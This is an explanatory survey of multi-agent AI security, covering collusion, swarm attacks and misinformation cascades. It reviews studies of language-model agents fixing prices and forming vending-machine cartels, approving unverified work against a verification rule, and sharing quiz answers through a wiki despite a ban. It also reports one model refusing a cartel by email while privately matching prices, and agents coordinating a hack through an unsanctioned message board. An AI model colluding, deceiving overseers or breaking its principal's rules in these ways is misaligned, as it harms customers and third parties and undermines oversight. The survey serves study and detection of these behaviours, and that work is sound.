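# Collusion, Swarm Attacks and the Spread of Misinformation Among Autonomous AI Agents

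## What the three threats are and where they arise

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions itself. Most agents today consist of a language model, some tools, such as a browser or a company's ordering system, and a memory that persists between steps. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents increasingly work among other agents, many of which belong to somebody else, and a group of agents can fail in ways that no member would fail alone. They can collude against their principals, attack one target together, or pass false claims to one another faster than anyone checks them.

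An online market for cardboard boxes will serve as an example. Four food companies each have a purchasing agent, and a dozen box makers have sales agents. Each food company gives its agent roughly the same orders: get 50,000 boxes by Friday, pay as little as possible, and never go above a certain price. The market's operator runs the website and publishes seller ratings, but it does not tell any agent what to do and cannot read the emails that the agents send one another. The market is therefore a decentralised system, meaning that no single controller assigns all the work or sees all the messages.

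The agents can affect one another by sending messages or by changing their shared environment, which includes the price list, the ratings and the order queue. Several agents can read and change these. Every other buyer can learn something from a low bid on the price list, whether or not anyone meant it as a signal. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines a multi-agent system to include both kinds of contact, which is useful because influence through the environment never appears in a log of messages. Even simple software can exert this influence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simple pricing bots on Amazon in 2011 that kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

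It also matters whether the agents have one owner or several. A software company that runs thirty coding agents on one code base is the principal of all thirty, so it can rewrite their instructions, read their logs and switch them all off. Nobody has that power over the box market, where each agent answers to a different firm and the firms want different things. Making each agent loyal to its own principal will not solve this problem. Hammond and colleagues point out that well-aligned agents can still end up in conflict if the people behind them have diverging interests. For example, a purchasing agent that obeys its firm perfectly may be the one that does the most harm to the box makers.

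### Collusion, swarm attacks and misinformation

Collusion usually means secret cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. Suppose the purchasing agents find that the box makers give in if no buyer bids above 40 cents. If the agents agreed by email not to exceed that price, economists would call it explicit collusion. Collusion can also be tacit, with no communication, as when each agent stops raising its bid after noticing that this only leads the others to raise theirs. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will apply well to AI agents, because their communication can look very different from ours. They also note that it may be hard to attribute intent to the simpler systems, and that existing law may not cover what the systems do.

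A definition for AI agents therefore cannot require secrecy or intent. Collusion is coordination between agents that serves them or their shared goal against the interests or rules of a principal or a third party. The agents that take part form a coalition. Whether coordination counts as collusion can depend on the rules. If the four companies had openly set up a buying group and the market allowed it, the same 40-cent bids would be ordinary business. The victim can also be the agents' own principal, as when an auditing agent approves padded invoices from the purchasing agent it was supposed to check.

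A swarm attack gets its force from many agents acting together on one target. A familiar precursor is the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which thousands of weak machines together send a website enough traffic to knock it offline. "Brigading" on social media, where groups of bots or people gang up to vote down a post, works the same way. An attacker can also use many agents to gather information. Each agent collects a fragment that looks harmless, but the combined fragments reveal something private.

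Misinformation here means false claims that agents pass on, whether an attacker planted them or an agent made a mistake. If other agents accept a claim and repeat it, the result is a cascade. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, describes how the effect of a hallucination changes as agents gain powers. In a model that only reasons and talks, a hallucination is a false answer. It becomes a wrong action once the model has tools, and can become mass misinformation when agents are connected.

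On the box market, each of these threats can turn into another. Suppose three of the four purchasing agents are holding their bids at 40 cents and one box maker refuses to sell at that price. The three agents start placing orders with this box maker and cancelling them an hour before the deadline. One cancelled order is a nuisance, but three hundred in a week leave no capacity for real customers, so the collusion has become a swarm attack. The market's rating formula counts every failed order against the seller. The fourth company's agent, which had no part in this, sees the low rating, drops the box maker and writes "unreliable supplier" in a file that other agents at the company consult, so honest agents are now spreading a false claim.

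The sequence could also start with misinformation, when one buying agent misreads a delivery date and reports a shortage. The other buyers then rush to the remaining sellers, who see what looks just like an attack as their ordering systems collapse under the load.

### Attackers, emergent goals and plain error

The three hundred cancelled orders could have three different causes. A human attacker, perhaps a rival box maker, may have directed the agents at the target. The agents may have developed the tactic among themselves because cancelling orders pushed prices down. Or a bug may make an agent place an order again whenever the confirmation is slow to arrive.

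Schroeder de Witt draws a similar distinction, between objectives that human operators specify and behaviour that emerges from what the agents have learned or from badly designed rewards. In mixed cases, a human picks the goal and the agents work out the means. The damage may look the same in all of these cases, but the remedies differ, because blocking the rival's account does not fix a faulty reward. Schroeder de Witt also describes a swarm with no attacker, in which a coordinating agent with a legitimate task directs so many other agents at one resource that the resource fails.

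Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal to a system, including a group of agents, when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, a test they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They give the hypothetical example of a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only raises engagement or filters out content that users dislike, but together the bots might steadily push users' politics in one direction. An observer who treated the group as having that aim would predict its behaviour better than one who studied each bot separately. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, or of any that posed an obvious risk. Eighteen months later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to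 coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Plain error is easier to demonstrate. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on US driving conventions, where drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. When the two shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning. The experiment was small and used an old model, but it shows how agents can fail together even when each follows its own rules correctly. Testing each driver separately under its own rules would not have revealed the problem.

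### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Security researchers call a property compositional if a system has it whenever all its parts have it. Safety among AI agents is not compositional in general, so a group of agents can be unsafe even if each one is safe on its own.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the smallest possible case. There are two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, and one forbidden outcome, f. A single rule connects them: anyone who has both u₁ and u₂ can reach f. Write cl(A) for everything that an agent can reach if it starts with the set of capabilities A. Then:

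- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is also safe
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is not

In the box market, let u₁ be knowledge of a company's price ceiling and u₂ be the ability to write to box makers. The forbidden outcome is that a box maker learns the ceiling. The company's finance agent knows the ceiling but cannot contact anyone outside the company. Its negotiating agent writes to box makers but has never seen the ceiling. A tester who examined either agent alone would find no possible leak. But if the two agents share a chat channel, the finance agent could send the ceiling to the negotiating agent, which could then pass it to a box maker.

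This problem arises only because some rules require two capabilities together. If every rule needed only one capability to trigger it, a group could reach exactly what its members could reach separately, and testing them one at a time would be enough. Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks in which AI systems use several tools, and found that 42.6% of the runs included steps that required capabilities in combination. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that such combinations are common but doesn't measure how many are dangerous.

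Spera acknowledges that none of this is new to security engineers, who have studied for decades how an intruder can combine several harmless permissions into a harmful one. The theorem also covers only what a group could do if its members pooled everything they had, and no theorem of this sort can establish whether they would do so.

At least one experiment has demonstrated this with real models, though a human combined them. In the 2024 experiment, which Hammond and colleagues describe, Jones and co-workers paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one whose safeguards they had removed. They gave the capable model the difficult but innocent-looking parts of the job and the weak model the parts that the other would have refused. On a task that involved writing vulnerable code, the two models succeeded 43% of the time together, compared with less than 3% for either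 model alone.

The obvious answer is to test the group instead of its members, which takes little computation but needs inputs that are hard to get. Given n capabilities and m rules that each need at most k capabilities, Spera's algorithm takes time proportional to n + mk to work out everything a group can reach. A company with thirty agents of its own could draw up a rough list of what each can do and which combinations it considers worrying. On an open market nobody has such a list, because no firm knows what the other firms' agents can do, and new agents can arrive at any time.

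### Where the threat models come from

Much of the groundwork is older than language models. Computer scientists have worked since the early 1980s on how a network of machines can reach agreement when some of them are faulty or sending false information, and by 2006 there was work on failures that emerge only when computer systems interact. Threat models for AI agents are much more recent. A workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced "multi-agent security" as a field in 2023. That December, Hammond (2023) presented "a big list of risks" in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk with the same title as the later report.

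The full report followed in February 2025 from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want and what people want from them. The failure is miscoordination when agents share a goal but don't cooperate, conflict when they don't cooperate because their goals differ, and collusion when they cooperate where people wanted them to compete. The report places swarm attacks and the spread of errors among seven "risk factors" that can produce any of these failures. The three threats therefore don't exclude one another, because collusion is a relationship between agents, a swarm attack is something a coalition might do, and a cascade is a way for problems to spread.

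Schroeder de Witt's *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (May 2025, expanded April 2026) approaches the same subject from a security perspective. It lists ten kinds of threat, which the table below applies to the box market.

| Threat | What it could look like on the box market |
|---|---|
| Privacy and information integrity | An agent's summary gives away its company's price ceiling, with no attacker involved |
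| Collusion and exfiltration | Purchasing agents fix their bids in messages that look like small talk |
| Exploitation | One agent lives off the price research of the others and shares none of its own |
| Swarm attacks | Hundreds of orders and cancellations tie up one box maker |
| Heterogeneous attacks | A fraudster splits a forbidden job among agents with different skills and safeguards |
| Oversight attacks | Purchasing agents mislead the auditing agent, or win it over |
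| Cascade attacks | One planted rumour sets off a chain of cancelled contracts |
| Conflict and social dilemmas | Every agent hoards boxes for fear of a shortage, and so causes one |
| Physical and embodied attacks | One hijacked warehouse robot corrupts the map that the whole fleet uses |
| Sociotechnical threats | Many seemingly independent agents tell a human buyer the same false story |

Misinformation appears under information integrity, cascades and sociotechnical threats rather than in a row of its own, which reflects how many ways a false claim can get into a network. Its harm is also hard to undo, which is one of the measures Schroeder de Witt uses to compare attacks. Although the market's operator can reverse a cancelled order, it cannot reverse the decisions that a dozen companies have already made because of a false rating.

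The enlarged version also sets out a model of the attacker. Security engineers traditionally describe an attacker by identity, motive, capability and opportunity. For networks of agents, Schroeder de Witt proposes several additions, including the source of intent and the degree of autonomy, or how much the agents do without a human steering them. Unlike the scripts already used in large automated attacks, which do the same thing every time, an agent can change its approach when something blocks it.

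The model also includes the attacker's position in the network, which determines whom it can influence directly or through others, and its radius of influence, which is how far the effects spread. An attacker in a poor position can still have a large radius. For example, a sales agent with only two customers can affect the whole market if it gets one false complaint into the ratings that everybody reads.

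These additions describe attackers but include no scales or measurements, so a defender can't use them to judge which of two attackers is more dangerous. The source of intent determines the remedy, but it may be the hardest to establish after an attack because the damage alone often doesn't reveal it.

In conventional security, when an attacker controls several machines on a network, engineers assume the worst and treat all of them as a single, powerful adversary. Schroeder de Witt suggests treating colluding agents the same way, but adds that such an adversary can grow. A coalition may attack other agents and take them over, or induce them to go along with its aims. In the box market, the coalition began with three purchasing agents. By the end of the week, the fourth company's agent was also helping to shut out the box maker, though it had not agreed to anything.

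## How collusion between agents starts and holds

In the box market, three purchasing agents hold their bids at 40 cents. Any of them could do better this week by bidding 41 cents, because it would get all the boxes it wants while the other two wait. Collusion lasts only if something discourages this kind of cheating. The usual explanation in economics is that agents expect the others to notice and stop holding down their own bids in later weeks.

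Suppose that colluding is worth C a week to each company. Cheating is worth D in the week it happens, and every week after the collusion has collapsed is worth N, with D > C > N. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a dollar next week counts compared with a dollar today. It is low for an impatient company, or in a market that may soon close. An agent that keeps colluding can expect

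C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ)

while an agent that cheats now can expect

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN/(1 − δ).

Colluding is at least as good as cheating when the top line is at least as large as the bottom one. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With C = 10, D = 15 and N = 5 (in thousands of dollars), the threshold is 5/10, or 0.5. At δ = 0.6, colluding is worth 25 and cheating 22.5, so the agents keep colluding. At δ = 0.4, colluding is worth 16.7 and cheating 18.3, so an agent breaks the agreement by bidding 41 cents.

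Collusion is harder to sustain with more members. If n equal sellers split a monopoly profit M, each earns C = M/n. A seller who undercuts the rest by a cent takes nearly the whole market for one period, so D is about M. If prices then fall to cost, nobody earns a profit, so N = 0 and the threshold becomes (M − M/n)/M = 1 − 1/n. Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, four need 0.75 and ten need 0.9.

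The formula assumes that rivals see cheating at once and never forgive it, and that nobody knows which period will be the last. If everyone knows which period is last, they expect cheating in it because no one can be punished afterward. That removes the reason to cooperate in the period before, and so on back to the first. Fast responses make collusion easier to sustain. If rivals can respond to a price cut within a minute, the cheater profits for only a minute, and δ from one minute to the next is very close to 1.

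The condition establishes when collusion can last, but not whether agents will start colluding. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same theory permits both near-competitive and near-monopoly outcomes. Only experiments can show which outcome a given kind of agent will reach.

### Pricing agents that never talk

The first such experiments used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps updating its estimate of the reward from each action. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that two Q-learning sellers could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. But the sellers needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so many economists doubted that such collusion would happen in real markets.

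Language models need no such training to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in charge of two competing firms for 300 periods. Each agent saw its unit cost, all the prices from the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. It also wrote a short note of plans and insights for use in the next period. The agents could not send messages, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

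Prices settled above the competitive level under both prompts tested, each run 21 times. One prompt repeated that profit came first, and the other included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices were much higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and the firms' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily write either prompt without thinking about competition law.

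To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes for the phrase "price war". Of the 239 sentences that contained it, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. They then rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with one of these sentences and let the run continue. Prices rose substantially, so the worry about price wars was affecting prices. The agents also cut their prices after a rival did, and kept them lower for several periods before drifting back. This punishment is milder than the permanent collapse in the formula, but it also discourages undercutting. The main result held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

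Other experiments used different kinds of markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms that sold several products divided the markets between them instead of competing in all of them. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce, and the market set the price. The leading firms held back output, which kept average prices 12% to 32% above the competitive benchmark.

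The number of sellers also affects collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient sellers priced about 22% above the competitive level. Three reached 36%, though more slowly, while four reached 11% and five reached 3%. The decline beyond three sellers fits the 1 − 1/n rule, but the rise from two to three doesn't. Collusion weakened when one seller was less patient than the other, and it broke down altogether when a language model faced a Q-learning program, which could not interpret the model's attempts to cooperate.

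The same language model can keep prices high or let them fall towards cost, depending on how a company sets it up. Bichler and colleagues tested pricing agents in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer, so standard theory predicts prices near cost. They ran seven ordinary learning algorithms against one another in all 28 pairings, and 25 ended up near the competitive price. Language-model agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every period kept prices high when they played each other. When the agents instead got summaries of their own profits and chose a spread of prices to use for the next 25 periods, prices drifted down towards cost. In some mixed markets, one agent set a high price and the other learned to price just below it, which kept both above cost. An auditor who inspected only the model and its prompt would miss how the setup and the other seller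 affect prices.

High prices alone do not prove collusion. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tried the same kind of two-firm market with the model GPT-6-Luna. Agents with no history opened near the price ceiling, above even the monopoly price, so replacing one of two apparently colluding agents with a new one pushed prices up. Cahyono discarded the pilot because it could not separate collusion from inertia. Fish and colleagues have stronger evidence than a price level alone, because their agents responded to rivals' price cuts and to the planted sentences.

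### The vending-machine cartels

Agents that can communicate have sometimes openly formed cartels. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which an agent manages a vending machine for a year. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

Anthropic's Claude models have been prominent in these tests. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's own report, lists price collusion among the model's problem behaviours. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel in the Arena and recruited all three of its competitors. A few months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that a successor, Opus 4.8, still took part in cartels, but less often. The trend reversed with Claude Fable 5, which was the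 only model to propose price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization". In another run, it refused a cartel invitation by email while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so the refusal would have looked honest to anyone who read only the emails.

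A contest in the summer of 2026 shows how easily such agreements break. The agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, citing TechCrunch). If every customer buys from the cheapest machine, Sol gives up one cent of a 65-cent margin and goes from a third of the customers to all of them, which nearly triples its profit until the others react. According to Vending Times (2026), Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

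The Arena's rules encourage agents to cheat on their cartels. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, includes the instructions for that model's test, which threatened to shut down all but the most profitable agents after a year. When agents compete for rank, a cartel that makes them all equally rich helps its members only if they can cheat on it. The agents also know when the test will end. Real firms mostly care about their own profits and expect to be in business next year, so a cartel among their agents might well be more stable than those in the Arena.

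### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Some collusion, unlike a cartel, needs no threat of punishment. In 2026, Shi, Zhang and Yang built a game in which two agents check each other's work and may approve it only after reading the other's complete log. The log never fits through the message channel, so the rule always requires them to reject the work. But the reward depends on whether the verdict matches the truth, and the work is usually correct, so agents usually score better by breaking the rule and approving it.

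In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculate the reward for accepting a partner's work without checking it, a habit they train agents out of. If the work is correct with probability p and a correct verdict earns 10 points, accepting it unseen earns 10p on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). With p = 0.87, that is 8.7 points against 1.3. An agent that obediently rejects the work learns after most episodes that its verdict was wrong, and this happens more often the better its partner is. In the original experiments, pairs began accepting each other's unverified work in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

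Accepting benefits an agent regardless of what its partner does, so the repeated-game condition does not apply here. Cahyono tested whether the behaviour stops as soon as the reward does, using three models and 15 histories per model. Each pair's history was saved once both agents had accepted each other's work twice, then resumed with one thing changed. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work.

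| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each violation | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| The same penalty, with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
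| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward was necessary to start the collusion, since pairs that had never received one never colluded. Afterwards, the agents' memory kept it going. Deleting only part of that memory (the chat, the private reflections or the reasons given for past verdicts) stopped the collusion in one of nine cases. In a small extra test, GPT-6-Luna agents could remember only their last five episodes, and their collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

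When one agent was replaced and the reward stopped, collusion fell to zero because the newcomer always followed the rule. The old colluder still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts. If the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept unverified work too. Collusion re-formed within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. It usually returned even when the newcomer was a different model, in 69 of 90 runs. Q-learning sellers, by contrast, stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted its prices to the old one.

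Fixing the channel so that complete logs could get through worked best. The colluders then accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. That is encouraging, but Cahyono designed the game and so knew the cause, while the operator of a real system may not know it.

The results come from one kind of task and from pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, which may be the pairs least likely to stop. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 episode in 25. Nobody has yet shown that a price cartel would be as persistent.

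### Meeting without an agreement

Agents can also coordinate without messages, rewards or shared history. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that two people who must meet in a city, but cannot arrange a place, will often both pick the main station. Such an obvious choice is called a focal point, or Schelling point. Copies of one language model should be unusually good at this, because they are likely to treat the same choice as obvious.

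*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava et al., 2026) measures how far such collusion goes. The study was prompted by agents that had used a package registry and a public wiki as message boards earlier that year. In its game, N copies of a model take the same quiz at the same time. Each of the four questions asks for the share of workers in construction jobs in a different US state. The correct answers are random numbers, so no model can know them from training. Each copy has private notes with two of the four answers, so in every round half of the copies have the answer and the other half need it.

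The copies share only a wiki, which has no search function and no list of pages. In each round a copy may add text to one page, then read one page by typing its exact title, then answer. A copy that needs an answer can find it only by guessing which page title a copy with the answer chose. The prompt forbids sharing answers with, or using answers from, "any other agent or party", and does not mention that the other players are copies of the same model.

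Tan and colleagues define the collusion rate as the share of chances to collude that copies use. A copy has a chance in each round in which it lacks the answer. It uses that chance if it reads a page where another copy has written the value and then answers correctly. A game with four copies has eight chances, so two uses make a rate of 25%. Tan and colleagues chose this measure over the share of games with any collusion, which climbs towards 100% in large groups simply because they have more chances.

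Averaged over five open models, the collusion rate was 17% with two copies of the model, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, Gemma 3 27B colluded in 93% of opportunities and Qwen3-32B in 13%, mainly because its copies rarely posted the answers they held.

The growth with group size follows from simple probability. Let h be the number of copies that hold an answer, and π the chance that any one of them posts it under the title that a particular copy will read. If the copies choose independently, at least one of them does so with probability

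1 − (1 − π)ʰ.

With π = 0.2, this is 20% for one holder and 83% for eight. Averaging this figure over all the titles that copies try, and allowing for wrong guesses on the pages and for copies that ignore what they find, gives a prediction based on the behaviour of pairs. It matches the collusion rate of groups of up to 16 to within about two percentage points, so a company could estimate the risk for a small group by testing two copies.

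In groups of 32 or more copies, four of the five models colluded more than this predicts. Part of the reason is that copies respond to what they can see others have done. When Tan and colleagues showed pairs of Gemma copies a real page from a 64-copy game, the share of copies that posted an answer they later received rose from 20% to 63%. Some Qwen3-8B copies instead gave up on the wiki after reading a page that contained only their own note. Such pages are rare in large groups.

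To test the rule against sharing, the team ran 14 models in groups of 16, with the rule and without it. These are some of the collusion rates:

| Model | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 32% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0.1% |

The rule reduced collusion in eight models and made no clear difference in four. In Gemma and gpt-oss-120B, collusion was slightly higher with the rule. More capable models did not collude more, with or without the rule. Sonnet 5.5's copies barely used the wiki even when nothing forbade sharing, so its low score is weak evidence of restraint.

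Mixing models lowered the rate. Two Qwen3-8B copies choose the same title with probability 0.30 and two Gemma copies with probability 0.64, but a Qwen copy and a Gemma copy match with probability of only 0.054. Much of the difference is as trivial as wording and capital letters. In a half-and-half group, two random copies therefore match with probability

¼(0.30) + ½(0.054) + ¼(0.64) ≈ 0.26,

well below the 0.47 average of the two pure groups. All 11 Qwen–Gemma mixtures colluded less than the weighted average of the pure groups, by 15 points with four copies and 6 points with 16 when the split was even. The copies of each model behaved much like a smaller group on their own. Mixing is thus a weak remedy in large groups, and it depends on the models having different habits. A half-and-half group of 16 still colluded more than a pure Qwen group would need to be worrying, and nothing stops two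 developers' models from converging on the same titles.

### Obedience, cooperation or collusion?

Whether these agents were only following their prompts, or cooperating as people would want them to, depends on the experiment.

The pricing agents studied by Fish and colleagues were told to maximise profit. They were not told to fix prices, did not strike a deal by message, and did not know that their competitor was a machine. A firm that asks its agent only for profit may therefore get a cartel it never ordered, and customers pay the higher price whether or not anyone ordered it.

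Vending-Bench leaves many more explanations for collusion open. The threat of shutdown pushes agents hard towards profit, and Fable 5's remark about simulations suggests it knew nobody would be hurt. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were in the same contest and did not propose a cartel.

In the game of mutual checking, obedient agents would have rejected, because they were instructed to earn rewards *while complying with* the verification rule. When Cahyono deleted the request to maximise reward from GPT-6-Luna's prompt after the reward had stopped, pairs still colluded in 59% of episodes, compared with 56% when the request was left in. Cahyono also took histories from before the collusion began, which consisted mostly of rejections, and changed the rule to allow summaries as evidence. The agents switched to accepting in 88 of 90 first verdicts, so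 they were not just repeating themselves.

However, the colluders showed no loyalty to each other. When an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived, none lied, even though a truthful answer lost their partner 10 points. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong, they accepted the work in only 2 of 27 cases. This looks less like a conspiracy than like two agents that have learned to ignore the same impractical rule. It still counts as collusion by the definition used here, because both agents gain by breaking a rule that their principal set, but a remedy aimed at secret plotting would not address it.

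Tan and colleagues forbade sharing because passing on answers would otherwise be good teamwork. Opus 4.6's 55% without the rule is most naturally read as teamwork, and its zero with the rule is obedience. Gemma's 73% is neither teamwork nor obedience. In pairs, Gemma colluded at about the same rate whether the prompt banned sharing answers, using them, or both.

The game doesn't show how the copies understood the rule. A copy might not count reading a public wiki as using another agent's answers, so it may have misread the rule rather than defied it. Gemma and gpt-oss-120B had lower rates without the rule, possibly because the ban itself puts the idea of sharing into the prompt. Tan and colleagues mention this explanation but have not tested it.

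## How collusion is measured and detected

Collusion and good teamwork can produce the same messages. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing teams of agents, quotes a private message from an agent to a classmate in a simulated school. The agent said it was taking the job of copying a poster and added, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" The paper presents this as an example of collusion, but the message would also be helpful in ordinary teamwork. Agents also sometimes plot at length against their team and then choose actions that gain them nothing.

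The quiz that Tan and colleagues designed had a clear test for collusion, but few real tasks do.

### Regret and coalition advantage

Nakamura and colleagues give the agents a task whose best possible result an auditor can calculate. They write it as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, which consists of:

- a set of agents
- a set of decisions, each of which belongs to one agent
- a list of options for each decision
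- scoring functions, which give or take away points for particular combinations of choices

The team's score, F(x), is the sum of all the scoring functions for a complete set of choices x. The agents are supposed to make it as high as possible. If x* is the best set of choices and x̃ is what the agents actually chose, then the overall regret is the shortfall

F(x*) − F(x̃).

Each agent chooses once, so the auditor doesn't have to work out which earlier step caused a loss. Calculating what would have happened if one agent had chosen differently also takes little computation.

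Overall regret can't identify collusion by itself, because agents also lose points when they choose badly. A second measure compares the coalition with everyone else. The auditor first calculates each agent's own regret, which is how many more points the agent could have earned with the other agents' choices held fixed. The coalition advantage is the average regret outside the coalition minus the average regret inside it. It is positive when members came closer, on average, to their best possible scores than outsiders did.

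Suppose a food company has four agents and six supply contracts to renegotiate, which would save it 10, 9, 8, 7, 2 and 1 thousand dollars. Each agent picks one contract and gets credit for the saving. Two agents that pick the same contract interfere with each other and save nothing. Two of the agents, A and B, form a coalition.

| What happens | A | B | C | D | Total | Overall regret | Coalition advantage |
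|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents share out the four best contracts | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B talk C and D out of the third and fourth contracts | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 22 | 12 | 6.5 |
| A and B plot, but both pick the best contract | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 19 | −7.5 |

In the second row, C and D could each have saved 8, so their regrets are 6 and 7, and the average is 6.5. A and B could not have done better, so their regret is zero. In the third row, A and B could each have switched to the contract worth 9, so their average regret is 9. C and D would have gained only 1 and 2 by switching to it, so their average regret is 1.5. The advantage is 1.5 − 9 = −7.5.

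These measures have a weakness, because the first row would look the same if A and B had secretly agreed to keep the two best contracts for themselves. Both measures would still be zero, since the company loses nothing and C and D have no better option once those contracts are gone.

Nakamura and colleagues have another language model, GPT-5.4, read the agents' messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. When three people rated 36 of the same transcripts, the model agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual person did. The researchers use both messages and actions to distinguish three kinds of collusion. Direct collusion appears in both, hidden collusion appears only in the actions, and attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper", appears only in the messages.

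### What a private channel changes

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents in a simulated software team a channel that the others couldn't read. The team was dividing up tickets, or small programming jobs. The prompts did not mention collusion and presented the private channel just like the public one. The researchers ran each of 19 models on ten versions of the task, with and without the private channel.

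The channel raised the collusion rating by an average of 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but with an interval of −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect may be zero. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which the main text emphasises as a sign of hidden collusion, but it would rise in about half of them by chance if the channel had no effect. The appendix concludes more cautiously that the channel mostly produced attempted collusion. Even that may be too strong if the ratings count messages like the one about the poster as collusion. A second channel also gives two agents more room to talk, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of secrecy.

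One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did gain a significant advantage in a longer test with 50 versions of the task. The team had picked it because its effect looked large in the first test, so the result needs repeating.

Agents colluded more clearly when instructed to. When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, their advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. However, models with higher collusion ratings did not gain more. In one set of runs, a pair of Kimi K2 agents gained little even when they chose first, and they did not take better options that were available. Prompts that encouraged deception and manipulation gave this model less of an advantage than a simple request to maximise the pair's reward.

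An agent may also be only partly disloyal. Nakamura and colleagues describe such an agent as maximising

(1 − λ)F + λG,

where G is the coalition's own goal and λ runs from 0, for a loyal agent, to 1, for one that ignores the team's goal. They tested several mixtures in a simulated hospital, where most agents ran departments and one handed out supplies. Coalitions that included the supply agent achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of departments. When the prompt told them to benefit themselves without hurting the hospital, they usually gained an advantage while overall regret stayed at its normal level. An auditor who checked only the hospital's total score would have missed them.

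### Two remedies, and the limits of reading messages

The team tried two remedies. In the first, another model read the private channel and posted a report of any coalition to the public one. Across 40 paired runs in which GPT-5.4-mini agents were instructed to collude, this cut the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. But the team prompted the monitor to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, harmful or not, so it would also flag harmless teamwork. The team did not measure how often this happened.

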